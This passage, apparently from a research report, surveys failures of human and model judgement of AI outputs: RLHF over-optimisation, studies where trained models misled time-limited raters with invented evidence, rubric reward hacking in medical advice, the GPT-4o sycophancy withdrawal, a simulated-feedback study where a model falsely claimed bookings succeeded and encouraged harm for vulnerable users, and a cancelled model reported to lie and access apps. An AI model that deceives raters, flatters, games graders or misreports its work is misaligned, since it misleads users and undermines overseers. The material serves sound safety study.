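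Vara also tried the method on her own work. Chakrabarty fine-tuned a model on her books, and it imitated passages from a novel she had not yet published, which the model could not have memorised. Mahajan, who has read her work for about 20 years, could not reliably tell the imitations from the originals. The test was harder than usual because Vara had deliberately included passages of her own that might pass for AI.

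Repeated reading would show whether the preference lasts. Readers can prefer a striking voice in a quick comparison but tire of it on a second reading, when they may come to like a quieter passage more. The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but two full-length excerpts take several minutes to read, so some of the remaining readers may have skimmed. If trained readers returned to the same pairs a month later and still chose the tuned excerpts, it would be harder to dismiss their preference as a first impression.

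Labelling each text as human or AI would also help, provided that some of the labels were false. If all the labels were true, a fall in the AI excerpts' share could reflect either prejudice against machines or a closer look at the prose. False labels would be most useful on the prompted text that trained readers disliked. If readers rated it much higher when they believed that a person had written it, they had been penalising its origin, but if they still rejected it, they had been objecting to the writing.

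## Human raters whose judgements train the model

When developers train a generator on human raters' verdicts, a mistake that the raters keep making affects the generator's outputs as well as the verdicts, because training favours whatever the raters approve. The generator's later outputs may then be harder for the same raters to judge.

### How ratings become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and developers collect thousands of these choices. They then train the reward model, typically a language model altered to give a single number, so that its scores predict the choices. The standard formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores r of answers A and B into a probability:

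P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model gives outputs A and B equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. That chance rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

Developers can use the finished reward model in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the generator writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The generator doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle repeats many times, usually without anyone reading the answers.

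*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a rater with limited time approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training directly optimises only the score, which reflects the raters' good judgement, their weaknesses, and the reward model's own errors.

Raters can reward a fault on average even if they sometimes notice it. Suppose they spot an invented quotation 30% of the time, and then choose the rival answer in 90% of cases. When they miss it, the quotation impresses them, and they choose the answer with it 70% of the time. The answer with the invented quotation then wins 52% of its comparisons (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 70%). The reward model will therefore score such answers slightly higher, and training will make invented quotations more common.

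### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as developers push a generator harder towards high scores. Human ratings were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models on most of those choices. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and used the gold model's score as the measure of true quality.

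To express how far optimisation had moved the outputs, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of producing answer y, and π(y) is the probability after optimisation, then

KL = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers and log is the natural logarithm. KL is zero when nothing has changed. If optimisation rules out answers that together made up half of the starting model's output, and doubles the probability of all the others, KL is log 2, or about 0.69.

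Best-of-n selection has a simple formula, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16, log 16 is 2.77 and 15/16 is 0.94, so KL is about 1.84. Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, d, which here is about 1.35. They found that true quality, measured from the starting model's level, followed

best-of-n selection: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The values of α and β depend on the reward model and the method. The α term describes the early gain, and the β term the loss that eventually overtakes it. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) with best-of-n selection and at d = e^(α/β − 1) with reinforcement learning. The table shows best-of-n selection with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

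| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The reward model's score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then successfully tested it up to n = 60,000.

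Two kinds of error may explain why answers improve less than the reward model's scores imply, and then get worse. First, training partly selects answers that the reward model happens to overrate, so the scores rise more than the quality does. Second, the later decline probably comes from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better among the examples, the reward model may go on favouring length after it has stopped helping. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing.

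Later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train a generator directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. A different curve fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the general shape.

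Even that shape isn't universal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes conditions in which quality only rises, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. A reward model's errors matter when they favour particular kinds of answer. Overrating every answer by the same amount does no harm, because the model still ranks them correctly.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how the number of comparisons, M, limits the possible gain. The gain grows roughly with the square root of log M or of the KL allowed, whichever is smaller. A developer who collects ten times as many comparisons can therefore benefit from only about 2.3 more units of KL. Their experiments raised M from 600 to 300,000, which increases √log M by only 40%.

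Aouad and colleagues also added random noise that changed about a third of the labels, and the pattern still held, with a slightly looser fit. Careless raters may therefore be a smaller problem than raters who share a blind spot, because random errors tend to cancel out as comparisons accumulate, while a shared error skews the reward model in the same direction each time.

Developers can also collect new ratings of the changed generator's outputs and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k such rounds would add βd log k to the final quality, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but helps less each time. New ratings can correct a reward model's errors in predicting the raters' judgements,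 but not errors that the raters still make themselves.

None of these over-optimisation studies measured how well people judge. In the experiments by Gao and by Aouad, the gold model both supplied the ratings and defined true quality. The simulated rater therefore had no blind spots, and it never preferred a worse answer except through the random noise that Aouad and colleagues added in some runs. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation.

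### Raters with three to ten minutes

Wen and colleagues tested real people on tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests.

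The researchers used 250 questions per task to compare outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, without telling the raters which model had produced each output. They trained one version of the reading model with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model built from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

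The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for code. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts almost as strongly (0.59) as two raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

| | Reading, specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
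|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Raters' approval rose in every case, but correctness barely improved. In the reading task with the specific reward model, the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points, from 41% to 65%, and raters' judgements ended up wrong more than half the time. In programming, the share of wrong outputs accepted rose by 18.3 points, from 30% to 48%.

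The raters tried at least as hard after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible people did not cause the result.

The raters' comments and the models' outputs suggest why the trained models' errors were harder to catch. On the reading task, both models invented evidence, but the starting model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant, and some of its arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model's arguments were consistent, and in one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics that a rater cited as the reason for agreeing. On the programming task, the trained model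 wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions. Raters found this code harder to follow and had to rely more on their own tests, and faulty programs could pass all of those tests. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, yet it was harder to catch than the starting model's program for the same problem, which passed 58%.

When the researchers instead rewarded outputs for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled raters much less often. The problem therefore came from what the earlier rewards measured, not from reinforcement learning itself.

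### A disputed training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found problems in its code. In December 2025 they posted *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which they later presented at the machine learning conference ICLR. In the paper, they argue that the training made misleading answers almost inevitable.

The raters could read the passage, but the reward model received only the question, the two answers and the generator's argument. It could score how plausible an argument sounded but couldn't check it against the passage. The generator received only the beginning of each passage, because the code cut the text off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and estimated that 86–89% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer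 the question.

A generator in that position can only guess an answer and then argue well for it. In a repeat of the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already answered B in 88.5% of cases before reinforcement learning.

They then gave both the generator and the reward model the full passages. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the generator reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed at about 50%.

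Chandna and colleagues attribute all of the original model's exploitation of the reward to the missing text, but one of their tests doesn't fit that explanation. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model and revised prompts, accuracy hardly rose above chance, yet the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The newer model or the prompts must therefore account for part of the difference, but the researchers did not test them separately.

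Their rerun also covered only one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. The headline increases of 24.1 and 18.3 points come from the other two. The specific reward model never saw the passages either, so its result is equally doubtful. The programming result is less doubtful. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable ones, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

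The human study was not repeated, so nobody knows whether people would find the corrected model's wrong answers more convincing than the starting model's. A model can become more accurate overall while its wrong answers become more persuasive.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had used flawed reward models deliberately. People with little time cannot check every answer against a long article, they argued, so a reward model that does not see the article imitates their situation. They added that widely used training software often shortens long inputs, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid this. They said they had neither prompted the models to deceive anyone nor rewarded deception. They still described the effect as unintended, but accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

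Their own results give the first point some support. Even with three minutes of access to the passage, raters misjudged more than 40% of the starting model's answers, so access helped them only a little. But the raters' lack of time doesn't justify hiding the passage from the generator, because without it the generator cannot learn to answer correctly even if the reward favours correct answers. The original paper also didn't mention that either model lacked the full text, so readers could not have known how unusual the training was.

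People accepted more wrong outputs from the trained models than from the starting ones, and the critique gives no reason to doubt those counts. The experiment therefore shows that training on a reward that cannot detect errors can produce errors that people also miss. It doesn't show that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the generator and the reward model have the information they need, and the published figures are a poor guide to how large the effect would be. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in released products trained on users' ratings.

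### Scoring rubrics and disagreement among physicians

Developers can score answers with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question, instead of asking hurried raters for an overall impression. HealthBench, a test OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health, with criteria written by physicians. A second language model, the grader, checks an answer against each criterion. In the simplest version, the score is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Developers first used such scores to test models and now also use them as rewards.

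Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 combinations of an answer and a criterion, most of which two physicians judged. They disagreed 22.5% of the time. Disagreement was highest (30%) on whether the answer asked for missing information when it should have. It was 26% on emergency referrals and lowest (19%) on whether the answer expressed the right amount of uncertainty.

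Physicians judged 77% of criteria to be met, and two people answering at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time. The observed disagreement therefore corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36, well below the 0.67 that trained writers reached when judging the quality of fine-tuned imitations. The physicians also had the easier question, since they judged one stated requirement at a time.

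*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the physicians' agreement on another scale, macro-F1, which averages how well two judges match on "met" and on "not met". A perfect match scores 1, and random verdicts with the right share of each answer score 0.5. The average physician scored 0.65 against colleagues, and 0.57 on criteria about how detailed an answer should be. The study's language-model grader scored 0.62, and OpenAI had reported 0.71 for GPT-4.1. A grader can therefore match individual physicians about as well as they match one another.

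Newer medical tests use physicians' agreement with one another as the standard for an acceptable grader. *LiveMedBench* (2026) measures its grader's agreement with physicians alongside the agreement between two physicians. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had three senior physicians in China judge 159 answers without seeing one another's verdicts. It accepts an automatic grader if its agreement with the physicians is no worse than the lower end of the range of agreement among them.

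This standard is reasonable for a test but weaker for a reward. A grader that judges most ordinary answers correctly can still overrate one kind of answer, and a generator trained on its grades will tend to produce more of that kind.

### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated errors by the grader from faults in the rubric. They trained a model on medical questions with either a weak grader or a strong one, and checked the results with a panel of three leading models. Early in training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak grader had newly credited the model with meeting. By the end, it rejected 65%. With the strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

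Using a stronger grader did not correct the rubric's flaws. The panel preferred the model trained with the strong grader to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

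Mahmoud and colleagues point to the rubrics' criteria. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and under 9% depended on the answer being accurate or leaving something out. People can list what a good answer should mention much more easily than every way it could go wrong. Software generated these rubrics, but HealthBench's physician-written criteria also put 76% of their weight on things to include.

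*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest to testing rubric training against expert opinion. It trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on software-generated medical rubrics, then tested the model on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The first set had detailed criteria for each question, the kind of score that training was meant to raise. The second had criteria that groups of physicians had agreed on for judging whether the answer gets the main decision right for the person asking.

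| | Detailed criteria | Physicians' agreed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on summed rubric scores | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, scored in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The trained model's answers were about four times as long. When told only that a baby had a fever, it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

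When a rubric adds up points, an answer can gain more from covering minor points than it loses by omitting urgent advice. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and one is telling the parent to get urgent help. An answer that gives this advice and meets three other criteria scores 0.4, while one that omits it but mentions six minor points scores 0.6. Grouping the criteria and giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group recovered about a third of the loss, while making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none.

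*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that during training on medical questions, a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern with learned reward models. It doesn't occur in every subject. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on summed rubric scores improved creative and professional writing even by a separate measure of quality.

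Language models judged the answers in all three studies, and no one appears to have published a similar experiment in which clinicians judged the trained model's answers directly. The measured loss depends heavily on the judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, scores on the physicians' agreed criteria fell by 28 points under the main grader but by only 8 under a grader from the same family as the one used in training. A panel of physicians might arrive at a figure between those two or outside that range.

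The same study also fine-tuned the model, without reinforcement learning, on example answers that were each the best of six by rubric score. That model scored 66.3 on the physicians' agreed criteria, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model. Choosing the best of six is a mild form of optimisation, with a KL divergence of about 0.96 from whatever model wrote the answers. Some of the improvement may reflect better answers to learn from, but the rubrics were evidently good enough to help choose examples, even though training directly on their summed scores made the model's medical advice worse.

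## Expert testers and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Besides paying raters, developers collect ratings from the people who use their products. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after training it partly on such ratings. Users who tried the new version before release liked it, but some of the company's own expert testers thought something was wrong. OpenAI followed the users' judgement and released the update, then withdrew it within days because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

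### Training on users' approval

ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down. These ratings are free and plentiful, but users may reward an answer for agreeing with them, and they often can't see what the system did to produce it.

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how badly training on user feedback could go. They had other language models play the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and rate its answers. After each round, they trained Llama on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

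In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and tended to rate the model lower when it mentioned it. After training, the model often told them that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement. When only 2% of users rewarded such answers, the model identified those users from descriptions of their character and behaved normally with everyone else.

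Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) mostly missed the change. In the 2% case, the trained model scored the same as the original model on these tests. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the false booking claims, but the model then steered users away from booking.

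Williams and colleagues used simulated users and chose situations where they expected problems. They acknowledge that the simulated ratings in one situation were unrealistic. The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users would reward them.

### What OpenAI's checks found

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in the company's early assessment, together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI gave no figures for the effect of each change.

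The new version then went through these checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, conversation, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users | Did not stop the release |
| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices, usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | How the model behaves in conversation | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

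None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, although its published guidelines for its models discouraged it. The expert testers were experienced model designers who knew those guidelines well and spent a lot of time talking with each new version. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly report sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

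Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a more specific warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They and their colleagues at *The New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. People in the user trial preferred this version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with extravagant language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

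Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves but left it out of their formal findings. The accounts agree that OpenAI knew of an objection and released the update because the trial users liked it. The company later called the decision "the wrong call".

### Release and withdrawal

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also acknowledged more serious effects, including answers that fuelled anger, reinforced negative emotions and urged impulsive actions.

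By Sunday the company had decided the update was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That version, from late March, had a milder form of the same fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version because it didn't want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding.

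### Why the testers noticed

The new reward made the model more likely to produce answers that users approved of, and the user trial measured much the same thing. Flattery would help a model do well on both, so the good trial result did little to show whether the training had gone wrong.

OpenAI describes no reward based on the expert testers' verdicts, though the guidelines they applied also shaped the rewards. The new reward signal had adapted the model to users, not to the testers, so the features that bothered the testers had not been trained away. If OpenAI started training on the testers' verdicts, they could become less able to notice such features.

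The testers may have noticed the problem partly because they talked with the model at length, and not only because they were experts. Users rate one answer at a time, and a compliment that pleases once can grate by the tenth time. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback. Ordinary users might also have objected if the company had asked them after a week of use.

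The flattery was also widespread enough for almost any tester to encounter it. A model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which misbehaved only with vulnerable users, would probably have behaved well with a professional tester. A user trial could miss such a model's misbehavior too. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about seven people in a trial of 10,000, too few to change the average rating much.

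### A single case in hindsight

People remember the testers' warning because it turned out to be right. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it has not published what testers thought of the others. If testers say every new version feels slightly off, their complaint about this one was not evidence of a problem with it.

The reliability of testers' objections depends heavily on their false alarm rate. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers object to 80% of the faulty ones. If they also object to 10% of the sound ones, about 47% of their objections are right. If they object to half of the sound ones, only 15% are right. OpenAI has published nothing that shows which rate is closer to the truth. The testers' hit rate is also unknown, but if they raised no objection to the March version, they missed a fault there.

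The content of the warning partly answers this objection, because a team that complains about everything would be unlikely to name the exact fault that users later found. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the tone team did name it, but their sources spoke months later, when everyone knew the outcome, and OpenAI's account is vaguer. Messages from the Slack channel would show whether the team named the fault, if they date from before the release.

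Even a fairly unreliable warning can justify a closer look. OpenAI could have delayed the update while it built a test for sycophancy, as its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022. To learn how much weight to give testers in future, the company would need to record their verdicts on every version before release and compare them with what happened afterwards, including for versions that caused no problems.

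### Whether testers can now stop a release

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release. It would do so based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when user trials look good. Testers' concerns can therefore stop a release in principle, although OpenAI did not say how many testers must object or how strongly. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

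In September 2026 OpenAI did cancel a release over a model's behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra was due out in October, and *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised task and the other on reporting what it had done.

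This shows that bad behaviour can now block a release at OpenAI, but the published reasons were test results, not testers' impressions. There seems to be no public example of testers' impressions alone outweighing good test results. Such a case could easily go unnoticed, since a company has little reason to announce that it dropped a minor update.

The commercial pressure that favoured HH continued. OpenAI released a less validating model, GPT-5, in August 2025. Two months later the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

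### Public voting on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also adapt a model to the voters on a public leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with a form of the Bradley–Terry model, which is also commonly used to train reward models. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them.

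When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. That version ranked second, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The standard version, which the public could download, ranked 32nd once LMArena tested it. LMArena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version "to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of its contests, in which its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and often full of emoticons.

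Meta had labelled the model "Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. The large gap in rank also exaggerates the gap in votes, because many models had similar scores.

The site can adjust its scores for length and formatting, but this only moved the experimental version from second to fifth. Voters may have liked that version's tone, which the adjustment does not cover, or that version may have given better answers. Votes alone can't distinguish these explanations. No panel of experts appears to have judged the two versions side by side.

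Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before the Llama 4 release. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the winner's score can benefit by choosing a variant that was lucky with its votes, by finding one that voters really do prefer, or both.

To measure how much scores vary by chance, Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same model twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The team discloses that several of its members worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

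In its reply, Arena pointed out that the identical models' margins of error overlapped, so their scores were consistent with equal quality. It also disputed the simulation of private testing by Singh and colleagues, who put the gain at about 50 points for 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points for 10 in another. Arena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants, equivalent to winning 51.6% of votes, and this gain shrank as new votes arrived.

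Arena's simulation estimates only the effect of luck, and its operators object in their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the other simulation also counts real differences between variants. They see no problem with those differences, because they think a leaderboard should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if voters prefer a variant for its better answers, but if they prefer it for its flattery or emoticons, the developer has selected for the kind of appeal that helped HH through its user trial.

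Training on Arena's data can also adapt a model to Arena's voters. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. Arena replied that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result is not direct evidence about human voters.

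The operators also denied having a secret policy. A year earlier, the programmer Willison (2024) had quoted a passage from their rules that allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously but did not mention entering many variants at once. Willison later criticised the operators' response for ignoring the main issue, that companies could choose the best of dozens of models and publish only its score.

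Some of the rules have since changed. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena introduced a public list of retired models in June 2025 and promised to release all the votes behind the leaderboard from July. Under the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a privately tested model's score stays preliminary until the model has enough new votes after release. A developer that wants a score listed before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

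These rules deal with lucky scores and with a repeat of the Llama 4 substitution. But developers can still test several variants privately, with no published limit, and Arena doesn't publish the scores of the variants they drop. Singh and colleagues had asked for a cap on variants, suggesting three at a time, and for the publication of every score. New votes don't correct for adaptation to voters' tastes either, because the new voters probably share those tastes.

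Arena has also begun to measure what models do. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records a ranking introduced in June 2026 that uses signals such as whether users download the files a model makes or have to retry a request. In October 2026 Arena added an index of failures that includes unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. A user who didn't notice a false claim of this kind might well have given the answer a thumbs up.

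## Mathematicians, proof checkers and AI-written proofs

A mathematician can work out whether a proof is correct, whereas voters on Arena can only say which answer they prefer. This is hard when a language model wrote the proof, because these models write invalid arguments as confidently as valid ones. Mathematicians can also use a proof checker, an unusually strict form of technical verification.

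### How a referee and a proof checker work

Mathematicians condense the proofs they publish by skipping routine algebra, citing theorems from other papers and calling some steps "standard". A referee works through the steps the argument most depends on in detail, checks that the cited theorems apply, and takes much of the rest on trust.

This process misses some errors. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), Castillo-Ramirez describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five, and he confirmed all five, including one in a paper of his own. Unrefereed papers also contain errors. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that AI checks of papers posted to the online archive arXiv found a central claim that needed reworking in about 6% of 656 papers from before August 2026, and in 1.5% of 137 papers from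 August and September. Many mathematicians now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, which may explain the fall.

To use a proof checker such as Lean, a person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows, by a fixed list of rules, from the axioms, the definitions and results already proved. Under one of these rules, for example, Q follows from "P" and "if P, then Q". Other programs can fill in small steps automatically, but the kernel checks those steps too.

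A well-known false proof shows the difference. Suppose that a = b and neither is zero. Then a² = ab, and subtracting b² from both sides gives

(a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b)

Cancelling a − b leaves a + b = b. Since a = b, this gives 2b = b and so 2 = 1. A hurried reader may accept the cancellation because it looks like ordinary algebra. In Lean, the theorem that permits cancelling requires a proof that a − b is not zero. No such proof exists here, so Lean rejects the argument, however well it is written.

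A reader still has to trust the kernel and check that the proof adds no axioms of its own and leaves no step marked unfinished. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, which reveals both problems.

### First verdicts and a reversal

Most AI proofs have had no formal version, so people have graded them. In July 2025 an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 points, a gold-medal score, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Three former medallists graded the proofs for OpenAI. Olympiad problems have known solutions, which makes their proofs easier to grade than research proofs.

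In *First Proof*, a harder test, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research in February 2026. They had solved each one in about five pages or less, and they kept the solutions encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions with AI. They set no formal grading scheme, so the companies that entered announced their own verdicts.

The Sociable reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first wrote that six of the company's proofs had "a high chance of being correct", based on feedback from experts. Within a week of publishing its attempts, OpenAI said it now believed one of the six, the proof for problem 2, was wrong, after reading the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

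The company did not describe the error, but the organisers' comments on another model's attempt at problem 2 show how such an error can be easy to miss. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro correctly reduced the question to showing that a certain integral is not zero. It then relied on a "standard" existence result with a condition that can never hold. Paul Nelson, who set the problem, found the error by looking for the first statement in the proof that was stronger than what is generally true. In other attempts, the model found a different function for each case, although the problem required a single function that works in all cases.

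Google's system, Aletheia, offered solutions to six of the ten problems. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, asked at least two mathematicians to assess each solution, some of whom were partly affiliated with Google. The experts agreed that five were correct. For problem 8, three outside specialists accepted the proof, but a mathematician at Google had doubts, so the team asked for more opinions. The final vote was five to two for accepting it. Nobody identified an error, but the two dissenters objected that a step joining local pieces of a surface lacked detail. The experts largely agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about how much a proof may leave out.

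The doubts were reasonable, because Abouzaid, who set problem 8, had found real errors at a similar stage in two proofs by other models. He could tell from the start that there had to be a gap, but in one of the proofs he found it only after a careful reading.

### Blind refereeing

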